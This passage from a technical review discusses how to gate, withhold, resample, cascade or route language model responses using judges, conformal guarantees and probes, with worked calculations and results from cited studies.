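The false discovery rate is an average over many repeats of the procedure, so the share of bad outputs in a single batch can exceed α. A more serious problem arises with very small batches. If the gate handles one response at a time, withholding it counts as zero errors, so the guarantee only limits the chance that a response is both bad and shown. A gate with α = 0.1 could meet this guarantee by showing 10% of responses, all of them bad. This would take a very poor judge, but a chat assistant that answers users one by one can't rely on the guarantee as it stands.

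*Online Conformal Selection with Accept-to-Reject Changes* (2025) adapts the method to outputs that arrive in a stream. The adapted version can later reject an output it first accepted, which suits a queue of reports waiting for review better than a conversation in which the user has already read the response. *Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* (2025) strengthens the tests by comparing each new item only with the bad calibration items. This limits the chance that a bad item gets a small p-value, whereas the original p-value limits the chance that an item is bad and also gets a small p-value.

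All these guarantees apply only to what the labels measure. If GPT-4 supplies the calibration labels, the method limits the share of responses that GPT-4 would label bad. *Denoised Conformal Alignment for Reliable Selection of Conditional Average Treatment Effect Predictions* (2026) addresses a similar problem in estimating treatment effects, where the true outcome is never available and calibration must use a substitute. Its guarantee is only approximate, but the error shrinks as the amount of data grows.

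### Trust or Escalate

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) uses a judge that decides which of two responses is better, and a gate that accepts or withholds the judge's verdict rather than a response. It guarantees that people agree with at least a share 1 − α of the accepted verdicts. This is useful for comparing chatbots, but it doesn't ensure that either response is fit to show.

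The gate needs a measure of confidence in each verdict. The probability the judge gives to its preferred response was much too high even for GPT-4, so Jung and colleagues instead prompt the judge five times, each time with a few examples of a different person's past preferences, and average the probabilities. Confidence is low when the five verdicts disagree. On AlpacaEval, this reduced GPT-4's expected calibration error from 0.217 to 0.095.

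They then choose the threshold as follows:

1. Collect about 500 comparisons that people have already judged.
2. Start with a very strict threshold and count how often people disagree with the accepted verdicts.
3. Calculate an upper limit for the true rate of disagreement, so that the limit is too low with probability at most δ.
4. Lower the threshold and repeat until the limit rises above α. Use the last threshold that passed.

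Suppose α and δ are both 0.1. At one threshold, the judge gives 200 verdicts and people disagree with 12, or 6%. The upper limit, which allows for chance, is about 8.8%, so the threshold passes. At a lower threshold, the judge gives 260 verdicts and people disagree with 20, or 7.7%. That is still below 10%, but the upper limit is about 10.3%, so the procedure stops.

Strict targets require many labels. Even if people agreed with every accepted verdict, it would take 22 labeled verdicts to show that disagreement is below 10%, and 230 to show that it is below 1%.

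Jung and colleagues tested this on summaries of online posts (TL;DR), with a target of 90% agreement, and on conversations from Chatbot Arena, with a target of 85%. They repeated each test 1,000 times with different calibration data. Their full method is a cascade that starts with a cheap judge and passes uncertain comparisons to stronger ones, ending with GPT-4.

| Method | TL;DR coverage | Runs meeting target | Chatbot Arena coverage | Runs meeting target |
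|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, all verdicts | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4, confidence at least equal to target | 89.6% | 42.0% | 95.2% | 0.1% |
| GPT-4, threshold fitted without a margin | 57.7% | 47.5% | 60.9% | 54.4% |
| Cascade, threshold with a margin | 55.7% | 90.8% | 63.2% | 91.0% |

With δ = 0.1, at least 90% of runs should meet the target, and at least 90% did. When the threshold was fitted without a margin, only about half did. The margin reduced coverage only slightly, though the comparison isn't exact because the cascade also uses other judges and a better measure of confidence. On Chatbot Arena, GPT-4 made only 17.5% of the cascade's accepted verdicts.

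People also seem to find the withheld comparisons difficult. When several people judged the same comparison, an average of 90% chose the majority's preference if the cascade had given a verdict, and 82% if it had not.

### From verdicts to responses

The procedure for choosing a threshold can also work for a gate on responses. The operator labels each calibration response as good or bad and sets an upper limit on the share of bad responses among those accepted. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) describes COIN, a method that does this for answers to questions. Unlike Conformal Alignment, COIN limits the error rate with high probability for the particular threshold chosen, so it suits an operator who calibrates once and keeps the threshold for months.

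The margin makes COIN cautious. A newer method, LEC, accepts a guarantee on average in return for higher coverage. It starts from the fact that the error rate among accepted answers is at most α exactly when

P(accepted and wrong) − α · P(accepted) ≤ 0.

Both terms are simple averages over all answers, which are easier to control than a ratio.

*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) extends the guarantees for verdicts. When the judge is uncertain, it gets a second attempt in another mode, and the method sets the thresholds for both modes together. Coverage was higher than with a single mode, and the rate of wrong verdicts stayed within the target in every configuration tested. The method needs access to the judge's internal probabilities. The paper leaves graded and subjective judgments, which a gate on open-ended responses would need, to future work.

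*Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) covers choosing one response from many. With several candidates, higher confidence no longer reliably means higher agreement, so the procedure for choosing a threshold fails. The method instead makes a shortlist that very probably includes the response people prefer, then picks one from it or abstains. This could make best-of-N sampling more reliable.

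### When users or the answering model change

All these guarantees depend on the calibration data resembling what the gate will receive. Conformal Alignment requires the calibration and new outputs to be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability. It also treats the answering model as fixed.

A change in the mix of instructions is enough to break the guarantee. Suppose the gate accepts 60% of responses to easy instructions, of which 5% are bad, and 30% of responses to hard ones, of which 25% are bad. If 80% of instructions are easy, the overall risk is

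(0.8 × 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.25) / (0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.3) ≈ 7%.

If users start sending equal numbers of each, it rises to about 12%. An operator with a target of 10% would then miss that target, even though the judge, the threshold and the answering model have not changed.

A small change in the inputs does limited damage. *COFT* (2026), which applies conformal methods to reasoning, gives a bound that depends on ρ, the largest factor by which any kind of input has become more frequent. If a method errs with probability at most α on the old inputs, it errs with probability at most ρα on the new ones. With a target of 10%, the measured error rate was 12% after a change in prompt style (estimated ρ of 1.3) and 13% after a change of topic (estimated ρ of 1.4). The same reasoning limits how often a gate shows a bad response, but not the share of shown responses that are bad, because the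 gate may also show fewer good ones.

An operator can correct for a known change in the inputs by giving more weight to calibration examples that resemble the new ones. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) tested this on a method that removes false claims from medical answers, calibrating it on easier questions and testing it on harder ones. Some groups of answers missed the target, and reweighting brought them closer. The mix of inputs can also vary in ways the operator doesn't know in advance. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) uses a classifier to estimate which group each input comes from. In a test on detecting invented facts, ordinary calibration was roughly on target, but its results varied more than the adaptive method's as the mix changed.

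*KMM-CP* (2026) gives two conditions for reweighting to work. The relationship between inputs and outcomes must stay the same, and the calibration data must include every kind of input that now occurs. A new answering model breaks the first condition if the weights depend only on the instruction, because the same instruction now gets a different response. Weights that depend on both the instruction and the response could work in principle, since the quality of a given response doesn't depend on which model wrote it. But this requires old responses that resemble the new ones, and a new model may make new kinds of mistakes. If users' standards rise, no weighting helps, because the labels are out of date.

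Jung and colleagues tested their method on unfamiliar answering models by splitting the Chatbot Arena data so that no model appeared in both the calibration set and the test set. The method still met its target in more than 90% of runs, with slightly lower coverage. This is encouraging, but the users and their requests came from the same website in both sets, and the guarantee covered only verdicts about which of two responses is better. A judge can compare a new model's responses correctly while scoring all of them too high, and a gate with a fixed threshold would then accept responses it should reject.

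A new set of questions can cause similar problems. The selector that Terven and colleagues calibrated on TriviaQA earned 0.042 per question there but −0.012 on NQ-Open. Scores can also drift while developers are still training the answering model, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* points out, so a curve fitted to an early version may not suit a later one.

*SHIFT-JEV* (2026) cites recent work showing that guarantees fail after such changes unless someone verifies them again. Verification takes fairly few labels for a moderate target. After an update to the answering model, the operator can label a random sample of 100 responses that the gate would show. If five or fewer are bad, the upper limit on the risk, calculated as in Trust or Escalate with δ = 0.1, is about 9%, and a gate with a target of 10% can keep its threshold. If six or more are bad, the operator should label more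 responses or recalibrate.

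## When the gate acts and what follows a low score

Self-J scores a response after the answering model has finished it. A gate can also act before the model starts writing or while it is writing. Acting earlier saves computation but gives the gate less information.

| When the gate acts | What the score can use | Work saved by withholding | When the user can start reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before writing | The instruction | All of the writing | At once |
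| During writing | The instruction and the text so far | The rest of the writing | At the end, unless the system may retract text |
| After writing | The whole response | None | After the judge has scored the response |

The last column matters for chat assistants, which usually show text as the model writes it. If a response takes six seconds to write, a gate that acts afterwards makes the user wait six seconds, plus the time the judge takes, before seeing any text.

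### Predicting quality from the prompt

After a model reads a question and before it writes anything, its hidden state contains some information about whether it will answer correctly. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes to predict this in models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. A linear probe is a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state. Probes trained on general trivia also worked on other sets of factual questions and predicted correctness better than the models' stated confidence did, but they were weaker on mathematics.

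Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, trained similar probes on mathematics and coding problems. With GPT-OSS-20B, an open model with low, medium and high reasoning effort settings, the probe became less accurate as the model reasoned for longer. From low to high effort, the model's accuracy on mathematics rose from 86.6% to 92.0%, while the probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. A small neural network reached 0.76 at high effort, so the hidden state still contained much of the information needed for the prediction. But in a separate test of predicting the model's success rate on competition problems, the neural network did worse than the linear probe.

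A predictor that uses only the prompt can't identify which attempts will fail, even if it estimates the model's chance of success perfectly. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of answering each of the easy half of its questions correctly and a 30% chance with each of the hard half. A gate with these exact probabilities could show the answers to the easy half, and 90% of them would be right. A perfect judge of finished answers could identify the failed attempts and show all the correct answers, which would be 60% of the total.

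### Stopping partway

*Knowing When to Quit* (Davidov, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) tests a gate that acts while the model is writing. At every token, a probe estimates the chance that the finished answer will be correct, given the text so far. The model stops when this estimate falls below the value of abstaining, on a scale where a correct answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0. If abstaining is worth 0.3 and a bad reasoning step lowers the estimate from 0.6 to 0.25, the model should stop, because continuing is worth only 0.25 on average. The same comparison sets the threshold for a finished response.

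Davidov and colleagues trained the probe on the answering model's hidden states. They let the model finish many answers, then labelled every token in an answer 1 if the final result was correct and 0 if it was wrong. A correct intermediate step is not enough for a label of 1, because the model may still go wrong later.

They proved that, with exact estimates, this rule does at least as well as never abstaining and at least as well as deciding from the prompt alone. It can do worse than a gate that checks only once, later in the response, because the model may correct its own errors. For example, it may make an error at token 50 that it would have corrected by token 100, but the rule stops it before then.

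The main experiments used two small models on mathematics. On OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, the accuracy of the answers shown when each gate withheld 90% of them was:

| Answering model | No gate | Best gate before writing | Best gate at token 100 | Gate at every token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 43% | 69% | 75% | 91% |
| Phi-3-mini | 16% | 34% | 33% | 64% |

Checking once at token 100 was hardly better than deciding from the prompt, and for Phi-3-mini it was slightly worse. Most of the benefit came from being able to stop at any point. On the much easier GSM8K problems, the models were right 87% to 88% of the time, and withholding a tenth of the answers raised accuracy on the rest to 92%.

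When the gate stopped an answer, it usually did so in the first half. When it withheld 10% of answers, it saved 63% to 86% as many tokens as a gate that acted before any of the answer was written, and when it withheld 90%, it saved 92% to 95% as many. The probe is tiny, so running it at every token takes very little compute. A probe trained on GSM8K worked almost as well on OlympiadBench as one trained on OlympiadBench itself.

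These comparisons leave out a judge that reads the finished answer, so they don't show how much accuracy a system loses by stopping early. They also rely on answers that a program can check. The method also worked on one other kind of task, avoiding toxic text, where withholding 30% of responses removed all the toxic ones and the best alternative had to withhold 60% to do the same. For open-ended instructions, the team suggests training the probe on a preference model's scores rather than on correctness. A judge like Self-J could supply such scores, though the probe would learn the judge's errors too.

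### Withholding and revising

The simplest response to a low score is to show nothing, or a short message saying that the system can't give a good answer. This requires no further computation. The other options require more, and are worthwhile only if they often produce something better than no answer.

One option is to have the answering model revise its response. Ye and Ng did this in two steps. The model first received the instruction, its response and the judge's score, and wrote feedback. It then used the feedback to write a second version. When they applied this to every response in their test set, GPT-4's average rating out of 10 rose only slightly, from 6.17 to 6.24 for their own 13-billion-parameter model and from 6.69 to 6.85 for WizardLM-13b. The gains varied by type of instruction:

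| Type of instruction | Gain, own model | Gain, WizardLM-13b |
|---|---|---|
| Common | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Coding | 0.01 | 0.17 |
| Academic | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| All | 0.07 | 0.16 |

Even these gains may be overstated. Ye and Ng report an overall gain of 0.07 for their own model, but its gains for common and coding instructions are smaller, and academic instructions are too small a part of their collection to raise the overall gain that high. The gains by category suggest an overall gain of about 0.03.

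Revision probably helped so little because the model that wrote the poor response also had to identify what was wrong with it. These models' ratings of their own work had almost no relation to GPT-4's, and the judge's score showed only that a response was poor, not why. Ye and Ng also found an improvement when they revised only the responses that scored below a threshold. Revising fewer responses saves computation, but an average gain of at most 0.16 points won't lift many from clearly bad to acceptable. A system that revises can also score the new version and show whichever version scores higher.

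### Why drawing again can backfire

The system can also discard a low-scoring response and generate others until one passes. This works well with a perfect judge, but each new response is another chance for an imperfect judge to accept a bad one.

Suppose the answering model cannot produce a good response to some instruction, and the judge wrongly passes 5% of the poor ones. The chance that at least one of N responses passes is

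1 − 0.95ᴺ,

which is 5% for one response, 56% for 16 and 81% for 32. Rho and Lee give a more general argument that allows for some good responses. Hold the number of good responses fixed and add a poor one. If a poor response was already winning, the new one either leaves it in place or beats it, so the result is still a false acceptance. If a good response was winning, the new one may displace it. More draws also bring more good responses, of course, and on easy prompts this effect dominates. On hard prompts, nearly every extra draw is poor.

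Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, show that this limits accuracy however much computing power is available. Suppose 10% of the responses to a prompt are good, and the judge passes 90% of good responses and 5% of poor ones. With a single draw, the system shows a good response 9% of the time, a poor one 4.5% of the time and nothing otherwise. If it keeps drawing until something passes, the share of good responses is

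(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 67%.

The other 33% are poor. The risk among the responses shown is one third in both cases, but drawing again makes users about seven times as likely to see a poor response. Across a mix of prompts, the risk would also rise, because easy prompts tend to pass on the first draw and most later draws are for hard ones.

Stroebl and colleagues studied two coding benchmarks whose tests miss some faulty programs. Weaker models wrote more wrong programs that passed the tests, so resampling could not make them match a sufficiently strong model. When wrong programs were penalized, the best number of attempts was often below 10.

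### Raising the threshold with each batch

Rho and Lee's remedy, best of mini-N in-loop, splits a budget of N responses into smaller batches and raises the threshold with each one:

1. Generate a batch of responses and score them.
2. Take the highest-scoring response from all the batches so far.
3. If its score is above the threshold for the number of responses drawn so far, show it and stop.
4. Otherwise, draw another batch. If the budget runs out, withhold.

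Their judge learned from annotators who could reject every response, so a score of zero marks the boundary of acceptability. To set the thresholds, they collect scores on hard prompts, where almost nothing is acceptable. Let F(s) be the share of these scores at or below s. The chance that all N responses score at or below s is F(s)ᴺ. For a single response and a threshold of zero, the chance that nothing passes is F(0). To keep it the same for N responses, the threshold τ must satisfy F(τ)ᴺ = F(0), so

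τ = F⁻¹(F(0)^(1/N)),

or zero if this is negative. Suppose 95% of scores on hard prompts are below zero. With 16 responses, the threshold has to be at the 99.68th percentile, because 0.95^(1/16) is 0.9968. With 32 responses, it has to be at the 99.84th.

This limits the chance that something passes to 5% for each check, but the chance over the whole loop is higher. With two batches of 16, something passes at the first check 5% of the time and at the second about another 2.4% of the time, for a total of about 7.4%. More batches would raise the total further.

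The method also uses the judge's own scores to find the hard prompts. Rho and Lee generated 150 responses to each of 500 prompts, and their statistical test classified a prompt as hard only if at most one of its 150 responses scored above zero. If the judge overrates every response to a prompt, that prompt looks easy and has no influence on the threshold, even though false acceptances are most likely on such prompts.

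They compared ordinary best-of-32 sampling, using a threshold of zero, with two batches of 16:

| | Best of 32 | Loop, raised thresholds | Loop, threshold of zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good responses accepted | 1,539 | 1,053 | 1,510 |
| False acceptances | 210 | 63 | 225 |
| Good responses withheld | 74 | 548 | 73 |
| Poor responses withheld | 177 | 336 | 192 |
| Risk | 12.0% | 5.6% | 13.0% |
| Coverage | 87% | 56% | 87% |

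The raised thresholds cut false acceptances by 70%, from 210 to 63. However, the table shows that the loop also withheld 34% of the good responses, compared with 5% for best-of-32. Rho and Lee describe the drawback as negligible because the mean reward fell only from 0.486 to 0.466. But this average presumably includes responses that the gate would withhold, since stricter thresholds should have raised the average of the accepted ones.

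Some of the improvement must come from being stricter. A fair test would raise the threshold for ordinary best-of-32 sampling until its coverage also fell to 56%, then compare the risks. Rho and Lee don't report this test. The loop's clearer advantage is that it can stop early. With a threshold of zero, it took 6.16 seconds on average, compared with 7.98 for best-of-32, but had slightly more false acceptances.

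All these figures come from Rho and Lee's small simulation, with a 270-million-parameter model, film reviews and simulated annotators.

### Deciding whether another batch is worth it

A system that has drawn one batch can estimate how much a second would help. Jacobson, Xie and Frazier (2026), in *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N*, first replace each score with the share of responses to the same prompt that it would beat. This puts all prompts on the same scale, which raw scores are not. If the best response so far beats a share u of all possible responses, a second batch of N raises that share on average by

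N/(N + 1) − u + uᴺ⁺¹/(N + 1).

With u at 0.9, ten more responses add 0.038. With u at 0.99, they add only 0.0005, so the system should usually stop. The method compares this gain with the cost of the extra responses and the delay, which it predicts from how long the first batch took. A slow first batch suggests that the server is busy, so the system becomes less likely to draw a second.

In simulations using real reward models' scores, the method matched best-of-40 sampling with 10.1% fewer responses when there was no penalty for delay. With a perfect estimate of u, it would have needed 25% fewer. When delay was penalized, the savings ranged from nothing, if a large batch took no longer than a small one, to 28%, if time grew in proportion to batch size.

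This rule can't replace a gate, because a response that beats 99% of the model's other attempts may still be bad if all the attempts are bad. Converting scores to shares removes any information they held about whether that is the case. A system could use the rule to decide when to stop drawing responses, then apply a threshold to the original score to decide whether to show the highest-scoring one.

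### Handing over to a stronger model

Instead of giving the same model another try, the system can send the instruction to a better one. In a cascade, a cheap model answers first, and a more expensive model answers only if the first response scores below a threshold. If the cheap model and the judge together cost c₁ per instruction, the stronger model costs c₂, and a share e of instructions goes to the stronger model, the average cost is

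c₁ + e × c₂.

With c₁ = 1, c₂ = 20 and e = 30%, this is 7, or 65% less than using the stronger model every time.

*FrugalGPT* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) introduced cascades of language models controlled by a learned score. The scorer was DistilBERT, a model far smaller than any of the answering models, trained to predict from a question and an answer whether the answer was correct. One task was to tell from a news headline whether the price of gold was rising or falling. The system first sent the headline to GPT-J, a cheap open model, and accepted its answer if the score was above 0.96. If not, it sent the headline to J1-L, a mid-priced model, and accepted that answer if the score was above 0.37. GPT-4 answered the rest. This cost 80% less than using GPT-4 for everything and was 1.5% more accurate, because the cheaper models were sometimes right where GPT-4 was wrong. The largest saving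 on any task, while matching GPT-4's accuracy, was 98%.

These models are now very old, and the tasks had short answers that a program could check. In *Is Escalation Worth It?*, Bouchard (2026) tested cascades built from eight newer models on five benchmarks. Two-model cascades were 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points more accurate than the best single model available for the same money. Allowing a third, fourth or fifth model brought no improvement in 118 of 135 comparisons and never added more than 0.43 points.

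Bouchard's explanation matters when a judge's score decides which questions a cascade hands to the next model. Handing a question over helps only if the first model is wrong and the next one is right. Suppose a cheap model gets 60 of 100 questions right, and a stronger model would fix 20 of its 40 errors. If a score sends those 20 questions to the stronger model, accuracy rises to 80%. A score that instead sends the 20 questions both models get wrong leaves accuracy at 60%, even though it is equally good at spotting the cheap model's errors. A score that mainly reflects how hard a question is will tend to send questions that the stronger model also gets wrong.

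In simulations with very accurate scores (an AUROC of 0.9), a third model helped on four of the five benchmarks when the score depended only on whether the current model was right. The benefit disappeared when the score also reflected difficulty that the models shared.

A developer can train the score for this purpose. Bouchard compared two scores based on embeddings of the prompt and the response. Using a score that predicted whether the current answer was correct gave an average gain of 4.1 points over the best single model. The gain rose to 5.6 points with a score that predicted how much more likely the next model was to be correct. A free signal, based on how concentrated the model's token probabilities were, gave a gain of 5.5 points. That result may not carry over to open-ended instructions, where token probabilities are a poor guide to quality. Bouchard did not test language models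 as judges, because the extra calls would add to the cost that a cascade is supposed to reduce.

### Choosing the model in advance

A router chooses a model from the prompt alone, so it pays for only one response. Amazon has put one into service on Bedrock, its platform for renting access to models. Feng, Srinivasan and colleagues (2025), in *IPR*, describe how it works. A small network predicts the score that a reward model would give to each available model's response. The user sets a tolerance t between 0 and 1, and the router picks the cheapest model whose predicted score is at least

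(1 − t) × (highest predicted score).

If the predictions are 0.80 for an expensive model and 0.74 for a cheap one, a tolerance of 0.1 sets the threshold at 0.72 and the router picks the cheap model. With no tolerance, it picks the expensive one.

Feng and colleagues trained the network on 1.5 million prompts. On their test set, the router matched the quality of the strongest Claude model available at the time at 43.9% lower cost, by sending 54% of prompts to the cheaper Haiku models. RouteLLM, an earlier router, saved 42.5%, and perfect predictions would have saved 70.5%. Choosing a model took about 36 milliseconds for a 500-token prompt and 65 for a 1,000-token one. Feng and colleagues measured quality with a reward model rather than human ratings, and they report test results but not customers' actual savings.

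The threshold is relative to the best prediction for each prompt, so the router always picks a model, even if it predicts that all of them will do badly. An operator who wants to be able to withhold an answer also needs an absolute threshold, or a judge that reads the response.

Lugoloobi and colleagues used their probes as a router and matched the best single model on a set of mathematics problems at up to 70% lower cost. Wider comparisons are less encouraging. *LLMRouterBench* (2026), which covers 33 models and 21 datasets, found that most routing methods performed about equally well and that several recent ones, including commercial routers, did not reliably beat a simple baseline. According to *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026), the best routers are a few points more accurate than the best single model, while choosing perfectly would add roughly twenty points more. *The Routing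 Plateau* (2026) tested 21 routers on five benchmarks and attributes much of this gap to the routers' failure to learn which model will get a particular question right.

Some of the gap may be impossible to close, because with 33 models one will often be right by luck, and a perfect choice made with hindsight includes those lucky answers. A cascade avoids part of the difficulty because it can score an actual response, but it has to generate that response even when it ends up discarding it.

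### Handing over to a person

Rho and Lee suggest that a customer-service chatbot should pass a request to a human agent when no response is good enough. Staff time usually limits how many requests can be passed on, and relying on a judge about as accurate as Self-J would waste some of that time. In the earlier example, where a fifth of responses were bad and the gate withheld a fifth, about half of the withheld responses were good enough to show.

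If staff received the withheld drafts along with the requests, they could quickly approve the half that are good instead of starting again, although busy staff might also approve some of the bad ones. Their decisions would provide new labels for recalibrating the judge, but only for responses below the threshold. To find false acceptances, someone still has to check a random sample of the responses that the gate let through.
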